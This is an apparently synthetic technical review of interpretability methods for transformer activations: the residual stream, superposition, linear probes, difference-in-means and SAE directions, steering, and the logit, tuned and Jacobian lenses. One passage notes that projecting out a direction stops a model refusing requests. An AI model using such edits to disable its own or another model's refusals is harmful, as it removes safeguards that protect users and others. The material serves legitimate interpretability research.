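# Finding, reading and steering shared subspaces in transformer activations, and where these methods fail

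## The residual stream and what it means for components to share a direction

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Training sets the network's weights, but nobody chooses what the numbers in the vectors represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out after training. Some of them study directions in these vectors that many parts of a network share. They try to locate these directions, read them to learn what a model is computing, and edit them to change what the model does.

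The *residual stream* is the vector that runs through all the layers at one token position. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Two kinds of component take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, here two matrices with a nonlinear function between them) transform the information at each position separately. Components pass results to one another only through the stream.

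Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, its embedding. Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

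Layer 30 receives the sum of the embedding and everything the previous 29 layers added. A vector that layer 3 wrote is still in that sum unless a component in between has added its negative.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. Suppose an early component multiplies its internal result $a$ by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds $W_O a$ to the stream. A later component multiplies the stream by an input matrix $W_I$. Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so the later component's input contains the term $W_I W_O a$, whatever else is in the stream and however many layers lie between the two. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I W_O$ a "virtual weight". The early component's output has no direct effect on the later component's input if this product is zero, and can have a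 strong effect if it is large. They also saw hints that some MLP neurons delete information from the stream, because their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights and so would cancel what they detect.

*Gears-Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* (RowanWang, 2022) presents this view alongside another, in which the stream is a draft of the model's output that each layer refines. The two views are compatible because later components can also read a half-finished prediction.

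The linear account is only approximate, because layer normalisation rescales the whole vector to a standard size before a component reads the stream. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that operation into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves a single scaling factor that varies with the input. The linear account is still a reasonable simplification for describing a model on ordinary text. The rescaling matters more for edits, because adding a very large vector to the stream shrinks everything else that the next component reads.

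### Why one attention head touches only a small subspace

An MLP block can in principle read the entire stream, since its first matrix usually maps the stream to about four times as many numbers, but an attention head can read only part of it. In a model whose stream has 4,096 dimensions and whose heads have width 128, a head multiplies the stream at each source position by a value matrix $W_V$ of shape 128 × 4,096, which produces 128 numbers. The head sums these results across positions, weighted by the attention pattern, and an output matrix $W_O$ of shape 4,096 × 128 maps the sum to a vector that is added to the stream. The combined map $W_O W_V$ has nearly 17 million entries, but its rank (the number of independent directions it can output) is at most 128, because every output passes through the 128 numbers in the middle.

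The bottleneck limits both what the head writes and what it reads. Everything it adds to the stream lies in a fixed subspace of at most 128 dimensions, out of 4,096. At least 3,968 independent directions at the source position have no effect on what the head copies. The attention pattern is limited in the same way, because the score between positions $t$ and $s$ depends on $h_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_s$, where the query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are also 128 × 4,096. Across queries, keys and values, at most 384 independent directions of the stream can influence the head.

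Two heads can therefore use the same stream without interacting, provided that one writes outside the subspace the other reads. Elhage and colleagues make this point and also note that the stream is crowded. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, 32 heads of width 128 would fill the space even if none overlapped, and a large model has many more heads than that. MLP blocks add to the crowding. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. Some overlap between components is unavoidable, so overlap alone doesn't show that the shared directions mean anything.

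### Directions, superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

Nothing in the architecture makes the individual entries of the stream meaningful. If we rotated the stream and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, but the entries would hold different values. Researchers therefore say that the stream has no *privileged basis*. Instead of single entries, they look for a *direction*, a unit vector pointing anywhere in the space that they take to represent one concept or variable, or a *subspace*, the set of all linear combinations of a few directions.

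A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. In *superposition*, a network uses these extra directions to store more concepts than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress artificial features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were active most of the time stored only the two most important, at right angles. When features were rarer, such networks stored additional ones in overlapping directions. Purely linear versions never did. Superposition depends on a nonlinear step that filters out small amounts of interference, and on features being rare enough that two overlapping ones seldom occur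 together.

Many researchers think large language models do the same, but this is still a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen for other reasons, even when there are no more features than neurons.

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the assumption behind most of the methods in this field. In its common form it holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions,

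$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the current input expresses it. The hypothesis does not require that $\alpha_i$ be a simple function of the text. Deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic may take many nonlinear layers; the claim is only that the result, once computed, sits in the stream as an amount of a fixed vector. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states the hypothesis more loosely, with a linear subspace for each concept instead of a single direction.

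*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis (every feature that a network uses is a direction) from a weak one (some are). The strong version looks false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and one type of recurrent network encodes token position in concentric shells. The weak version is much harder to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how researchers label it. In a model trained on records of Othello games, linear classifiers trained to distinguish white discs from black ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The activations did encode the board linearly, but not in the terms that people first tried.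 Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

### Reading, adding and projecting out

Three operations recur in almost every experiment. For an activation $h$ and a unit vector $v$:

- reading: $r = v^\top h$, the amount of $v$ in $h$;
- adding: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength;
- projecting out: $h \leftarrow h - (v^\top h)\,v$, after which the reading along $v$ is zero.

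*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies the second formula to make a model refuse requests and the third to stop it refusing. To remove the part of $h$ that lies in a subspace, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h - QQ^\top h$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

When two concept directions overlap, meaning their inner product is not zero, projecting out or adding one also changes the reading along the other. For example, suppose a two-dimensional stream has activation $h = (3, 1)$, and two concepts have directions $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, with an inner product of 0.6. The reading along $v$ is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. Projecting out $u$ changes the activation to $(0, 1)$ and lowers the reading along $v$ to 0.8, a loss of more than two thirds. Adding $2u$ to the original activation raises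 the reading along $v$ to 3.8.

How much harm this does depends on how the rest of the network reads $v$. If $h$ really is a sum of amounts of $u$ and $v$, those amounts are 2.25 and 1.25, since $2.25\,u + 1.25\,v = (3, 1)$. The reading of 2.6 was therefore contaminated from the start. A component that read with the vector $(0, 1.25)$, which is perpendicular to $u$, would get the correct 1.25, and it would still get 1.25 after the projection. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, build their analysis on this difference between the vector $a_i$ that represents feature $i$ and the vector $b_i$ that reads it. If $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, the reading for feature $i$ is

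$$\hat z_i = \sum_j z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle,$$

and every term with $j \neq i$ is interference. What has to be small is the overlap between one feature's reading vector and the *other* features' representation vectors. Two representation vectors may lie close together without harm, and a feature's own two vectors may even be nearly perpendicular to each other. This odd geometry requires long vectors, though. If all of them have length close to 1, each feature's two vectors nearly coincide.

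When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of reading vectors removes all interference, so a network needs enough dimensions to keep it tolerable. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once and the decoder may be nonlinear, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. For linear readings, Garg and colleagues prove that the requirement grows almost with the square of $k$. About $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice, and no linear scheme can do much better. Because the requirement grows only logarithmically with $m$, a stream could hold a very large number of features, provided that few are active at once.

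The distinction between writing and reading vectors also affects what researchers can conclude from probes and steering vectors. A *probe*, a linear classifier that predicts a label from activations, supplies a reading vector. A steering vector, which a researcher adds to the activations to change behaviour, is a writing vector. Code stores both as arrays of the same length, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they respond differently to a change of coordinates. Leaving normalisation aside, one could double the first axis of a two-dimensional stream, halve every weight that reads from it, and have the same model. A steering vector $(1, 1)$ would then become $(2, 1)$, while a probe $(1, 1)$ would become $(0.5, 1)$, and their cosine would fall from 1 to 0.8. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on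 the chosen coordinates as well as on the model.

### Decodable, used, shared, privileged

A researcher who reports that a direction represents some variable may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

The weakest claim is that the variable is *decodable*, meaning that someone can recover it from the activations, usually with a probe. This shows that the activations contain the information in a linear form. But the researcher added the probe, and the model itself may contain nothing that does the same job.

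The model *uses* the variable if changing the encoded value would change its behaviour, and only an intervention can show that. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) separated decodability from use in a setting where the right answer is known. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which every closing bracket must match the latest opening bracket still unclosed. Probes could recover how deeply nested a position was and how far apart two tokens were in the nesting tree. Deleting the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and deleting a low-dimensional distance subspace barely reduced it. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on long-distance matches by about 97 percentage points,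 compared with 1.4 points for a random link. The deletions show that the model can do without those directions in the stream, but not that they play no part. Further edits inside the attention computation indicated that depth and distance help direct attention to the right bracket.

Larger models show a similar gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that hierarchical relations were linearly decodable in all four models it covers, but that in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions often had only weak control over word predictions. An activation can also affect a model's output even when a probe fails to find the relevant information in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count objects in images, and reports that probes found little information about the count in certain middle-layer activations,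 yet replacing those activations changed the answer.

A direction is *shared* if many components write to it or read from it. *Talking Heads* (Merullo et al., 2024) reports low-rank subspaces that earlier layers write to and later layers read from in two language models, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. This is good evidence of a channel between particular layers, but a claim of broad sharing also needs a baseline because of the crowding described above. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, a random direction has on average 1/32 of its squared length inside any given 128-dimensional subspace, so even a random direction is "shared" to that extent. A direction would be interesting if it overlapped with many components by clearly more than chance, or by more than other meaningful directions do.

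The hardest claim to establish is that an encoding is *privileged*, meaning that the model relies on it in preference to other encodings of the same information. (A privileged basis is a separate idea, which concerns the coordinate axes.) *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, claims that the J-space, a set of activations built from vectors tied to words the model might say, is both shared and privileged. Transformers often carry the same information in several places, and as Barez and colleagues note about refusal, a direction that steers a behaviour need not be the only structure behind it. Theory can single out one encoding under strong assumptions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that activations are exact sums of at most $K$ features and that the features occur in sufficiently varied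 combinations. Any other efficient dictionary, meaning one whose size or description length cannot be improved without worsening the other, must then sometimes use at least $2K$ features for one input. That would make the original dictionary a more compact description of the activations, but it would not show that the network's later layers depend on it. Showing that requires editing the favoured encoding and a competing encoding of the same information, with edits of matched size, and seeing which one the model's behaviour follows.

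## Directions found from labelled or recorded activations

The way to look for a direction that takes the least compute is to run a model on a collection of texts, store the residual-stream vectors from one layer, and analyse them without running the model again. Researchers mostly do this with linear probes, differences of means, principal components or sparse autoencoders. These methods need different amounts of labelling, and on the same data they can return directions tens of degrees apart.

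### What each method optimises

A linear probe needs activations $h_i$ with labels $y_i$, say 1 for texts that express a concept and 0 for texts that don't. Training is usually logistic regression, which chooses a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(w^\top h_i + b) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w^\top h_i + b)\big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher gets back a direction, $w$, and a threshold for deciding the label. Nothing in this objective refers to what the model does with $h$ afterwards.

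A difference-in-means vector needs the same labelled activations but no training. The researcher averages the activations in each class and subtracts the negative mean from the positive one, $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, often rescaling the result to unit length. This vector is a natural one to add to activations when steering, because it is the average displacement from texts without the property to texts with it. It also includes any other average difference between the two sets. If the positive examples happen to be more formal, $v$ partly encodes formality.

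Using principal components requires contrast pairs, which are prompts that differ in the property and in little else, such as the same statement preceded by an instruction to be honest in one prompt and to lie in the other. The researcher takes the difference $d_i$ within each pair and finds the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\sum_i (v^\top d_i)^2$. The sign of $v$ is arbitrary, so the researcher has to check which direction along it corresponds to honesty. Standard software subtracts the mean before finding components, which removes the mean difference the researcher wants. Reversing a random half of the pairs avoids this problem, because it brings the mean close to zero and leaves every $(v^\top d_i)^2$ unchanged.

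A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither labels nor pairs, only a very large store of activations. It consists of an encoder matrix $E$ and a decoder matrix $D$ with many more columns than the stream has dimensions. In the form given by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, training minimises

$$\sum_{h} \Big[\, \lVert h - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh)\rVert_0 \Big],$$

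where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $h$. The second counts how many entries are active, although in practice a smoother penalty stands in for the count. Each column of $D$ is a candidate direction for writing, and the matching row of $E$ reads it. The directions arrive without names, so researchers infer a meaning from the texts that activate each one. Barez and colleagues list several known failures, among them features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change with the random seed.

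### Checking what the probe learned by itself

A flexible probe can reach high accuracy by memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, using activations from ELMo, an older, recurrent language model. Their real task was to tag each word with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

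A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy. The two measures could also rank layers differently, as linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second.

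Later papers disputed the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control always gives "love" the same tag, whereas in real text the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the ideal model for the control only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method appeared to be the least selective probe on a control task, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorisation takes extra bits, so the measure penalises it without any tuning of the probe's size.

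Control tasks are still in use, and the better ones test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

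### Why the best classifier can be a poor handle

Even a probe that passes every control may be a bad vector to add to the stream. Take two classes of activations in a two-dimensional stream, with means at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. In both classes each coordinate has Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the noise in the two coordinates has correlation 0.9. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so on its own it carries no information about the label. But it does reveal most of the noise in the first coordinate, and a classifier can subtract that noise. The optimal linear classifier points along

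$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; (1, -0.9),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance. This is about 42 degrees away from the difference in means. The first principal component of randomly matched pairs is off by 21 degrees in the other direction, towards the noise.

| Method | Direction | Correct classifications | Where a push from (−1, 0) lands when the first coordinate reaches 1 |
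| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 84% | (1, 0) |
| Optimal probe | (1, −0.9) | 98.9% | (1, −1.8) |
| First principal component | (1, 0.38) | 77% | (1, 0.77) |

The probe is by far the best classifier, but steering along it also lowers the second coordinate by 1.8. Allowing for the shape of the noise, only about one in 5,000 members of the target class lies as far from the class mean as the steered point. The probe's output does not reveal this. It is 2.62 at the steered point, compared with 1 at the target class mean, so by that measure steering has worked better than expected. If later layers use the second coordinate for something else, steering disturbs that too, and if they ignore it, about 45% of the steering vector's squared length has no effect.

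The difference in means does well in this example because the classes differ only in the concept. (The example also puts principal components at a disadvantage, because the two members of each pair have different noise. If they had the same noise, it would cancel and the component would be exactly $(1, 0)$.) In real data, the classes can differ in other ways too. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real places and facts and about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly on held-out examples. The difference-in-means direction also separated them perfectly, yet adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. Their best explanation is that the direction had picked up differences in how the prompts were built. They also found an SAE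 feature that fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change refusals.

Galeone and colleagues built a second detector from the output weights of hand-chosen words. It was nearly perpendicular to the difference in means, with a cosine of 0.11, though both separated the classes almost perfectly. Both can work because, with 100 questions and 2,304 dimensions, infinitely many directions fit the labels, and the labels don't indicate which one later layers use. The researchers had hoped that the cosine between a detecting direction and a refusal direction might predict whether a behaviour can be steered, but it was close to the chance level for both steerable and unsteerable behaviours.

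Good separation along the difference in means is still, on average, a useful sign of more reliable steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found this association across 36 behaviours in the older Llama 2-7B-Chat. The Gemma result shows that good separation does not guarantee reliable steering.

### Measuring what a direction can do downstream

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (October 2026), Shafran and Geva worked out what else a direction needs. They tested 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each concept, they identified the vocabulary tokens that appeared in texts expressing it but never in neutral texts, and measured how much total probability a small push moved onto those tokens.

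Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation, so that a small push $v$ changes the scores by about $Jv$. Let $p$ be the current next-token distribution and $r_c$ a vector with 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 elsewhere. To first order, the change in the concept's probability is

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv),$$

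where the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its probability. The first factor, *capacity*, is how strongly the push changes the output in any way. *Responsiveness*, the middle one, equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ when the concept's tokens already hold total probability $q$, so it is tiny if the context makes those tokens very unlikely. The last factor, *alignment*, is whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others.

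Capacity does not depend on the concept. Its square is $v^\top G v$, with

$$G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J,$$

and a push of strength $\alpha$ should change the output distribution by a KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) of about $\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2} v^\top G v$. Shafran and Geva checked this prediction with 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the measured changes followed it closely. Most directions do very little. In the median case the sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or roughly 1% of the stream's dimensions. Difference-in-means vectors had 26.4% more capacity than ordinary probes and 90.4% more than random directions.

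Capacity and responsiveness matter as much as alignment. In 16,000 web texts, low capacity cut the effect of adding a difference-in-means vector by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could make the vector suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The best direction for a concept also changed from one context to the next. When Shafran and Geva applied a direction computed in one context to another, it kept at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction there, and less than 10% in early layers. Any fixed vector is therefore a compromise between contexts, however a researcher finds it. Choosing where to apply the vector helps. Steering only the quarter of positions with the largest predicted effect worked better than steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 settings.

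Their *causal probes* correct ordinary probes by restricting them to a high-capacity subspace. For each concept and layer, they average $G$ over the training texts, counting effects on the current prediction and on up to seven later ones. The leading eigenvectors of this average, up to 128, span the subspace. They then train a logistic probe as usual but project its weights back into the subspace after every update. In the two-dimensional example above, if the second coordinate had no effect on later layers, this procedure would turn $(1, -0.9)$ into $(1, 0)$. The probe would lose accuracy and coincide with the difference in means.

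Something similar happened in the real models. Shafran and Geva steered continuations of 16 neutral openings and scored each by the harmonic mean of a language model's grades for the concept and for fluency. With 128 dimensions, causal probes improved on ordinary probes' scores by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, while median classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Causal probes often did about as well as difference-in-means vectors, which take much less computation. Shafran and Geva also plot scores for ReFT-r1, a supervised method that trains a single direction for steering, but all the percentage gains they quote are relative to ordinary probes.

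The study is good evidence that ordinary probes put much of their weight on directions that later layers barely use. It is weaker evidence that causal probes are a useful tool, because the difference in means performs almost as well. Causal probes also require derivatives of the model's output, which cannot be computed from stored activations alone.

### When one direction is too few

These methods assume that a concept has a single direction. Truth is a well-known case where that assumption seems to fail. *Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes a two-dimensional subspace with one axis for truth in general and another whose sign flips when a statement contains a negation. In an idealised version, true and false affirmative statements sit at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and true and false negated ones at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. A researcher who has only affirmative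 examples will find the direction $(1, 1)$, but every negated statement's projection onto it is zero, whether the statement is true or false. Training on both kinds recovers the general axis. Later work disputes how far any such geometry carries over. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for example, cites *The geometries of truth are orthogonal across tasks* (Azizian et al., 2025).

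The days of the week need two dimensions for a different reason. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible because the two are roughly independent. The researchers searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE directions with high cosine similarity and examining the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the seven days in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many directions because the sparsity penalty would apply twice if it described each point with two axes, so a single SAE direction may capture only part of a feature.

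They then edited the circle while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the starting day to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. Tuesday and Sunday have the same projection, so this direction alone cannot be used to distinguish them. Projecting it out does not remove the weekday, because the remaining coordinate still takes seven different values. Adding the vector from Monday to Thursday moves the activation in a straight line, and halfway along it is only 22% of the radius from the centre,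 where no day lies. A clean edit has to set both coordinates together.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along a straight path with steering along a curved one in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week at layer 28. Steering along the curve moved the model's prediction through the days in order, while steering along the straight path made probability jump between days that are not neighbours.

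*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little evidence in Llama-3.1-8B that points between two days on the circle mean something, such as late on Monday evening. Engels and colleagues had seen hints that they do in Mistral, where "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours. In Llama, clock times moved activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

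When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output stayed almost constant near each day and switched quickly between days. They interpret this as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, and think steering at layer 28 gave a smooth result because that layer is close to the output. They caution that nobody yet knows why such plateaus form, and weekdays are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour or age might behave differently.

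The circle also does not show how the model does its arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. The inputs combine at layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle of months or weekdays at the final token until layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the edits by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day before the arithmetic began.

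At layer 18, Feucht and colleagues found other circles, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, using probes trained only on addition problems. Steering with these probes changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours as predicted, though this required steering at ten times the circles' natural radius. A probe can therefore work well for steering when it captures a variable that the model computes with.

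## Directions found from derivatives: the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Causal probes start from labels and use derivatives to discard directions that have little effect on later layers. Lenses are a family of methods that need no labels, because they name each direction with a token from the model's vocabulary. A lens provides a direction for each token at every layer, and the reading along that direction scores how strongly an activation favours the token. The researcher sorts the scores and inspects the highest-scoring tokens.

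### Three lenses

At its last layer, a transformer normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into next-token probabilities. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same steps to an activation from an earlier layer:

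$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens assumes that layer $\ell$ already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. This is reasonable near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change that direction. Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that the readouts were unreliable in early layers, that they were biased towards certain tokens, and that the method failed entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

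The *tuned lens* tries to correct the logit lens by passing the activation through a map $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ before unembedding it. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the readout match the model's final output distribution. The tuned lens therefore predicts the output well, but this is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know what the model has computed by layer $\ell$.

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, uses a derivative in place of a trained map. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final-layer state $z_{t'}$ at every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives that describes this effect to first order. The J-lens averages it over source positions, target positions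 and prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then unembeds the result as the logit lens does:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

Each token's *J-lens vector* is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also includes the final normalisation and writes the vector for token $w$ as $d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top \Gamma^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's row of $W_U$ and $\Gamma$ holds the normalisation's learned gains. The token's score is the inner product of $d_\ell(w)$ with the activation, divided by a number that is the same for all tokens, so the tokens can be ranked by their inner products alone.

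The matrix takes little compute to build. Each prompt needs one backward pass per coordinate of the final state, and each pass yields one row of the matrix for every layer. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, but in their tests a lens built from only ten prompts beat the two older lenses. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports building a lens for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight GPUs.

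### What averaging keeps and what it discards

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the derivative of some token's score with respect to the activation is $(1, 2)$ in one context and $(1, -2)$ in another. The average is $(1, 0)$. It keeps the first coordinate's effect, which is the same in both contexts, but the second coordinate's effect cancels because increasing that coordinate raises the score in one context and lowers it by the same amount in the other.

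Gurnee and colleagues want this cancellation. They argue that a derivative from a single prompt mixes a general disposition to say a word with the way the concept is used in that one context, and that averaging isolates the general part. But in the example, the lens gives the activation $(0, 1)$ a score of zero, although in each context the second coordinate affects the token twice as strongly as the first. A low score therefore doesn't show that a direction has no effect on a word. Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for a concept changes from one context to the next, which suggests that averaging often hides effects like this.

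The lens also multiplies $J_\ell$ by the whole activation, even though a derivative describes the effect of small changes. The result is therefore best treated as a score for ranking words rather than a prediction of the model's output.

### The J-space is a union of cones

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that a *sparse, non-negative* combination of J-lens vectors can reach, using at most $k$ of the vectors. They usually keep $k$ to 25 or fewer. Despite its name, the J-space is not a low-dimensional subspace. There are more J-lens vectors than the stream has dimensions, and in the layers of interest they span most of the stream. Without the limits on sparsity and sign, almost any activation can therefore be written as a linear combination of J-lens vectors in many different ways.

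In a three-dimensional stream with J-lens vectors along the three axes and $k = 2$, the J-space consists of three quarter-planes, like two walls and a floor meeting in the corner of a room. It contains the points $(3, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ but not their sum $(3, 2, 1)$ or the negative of the first, $(-3, -2, 0)$, so it is not a subspace. Each quarter-plane is a cone, meaning that multiplying any point in it by a positive number gives another point in it, and the J-space is the union of all such cones.

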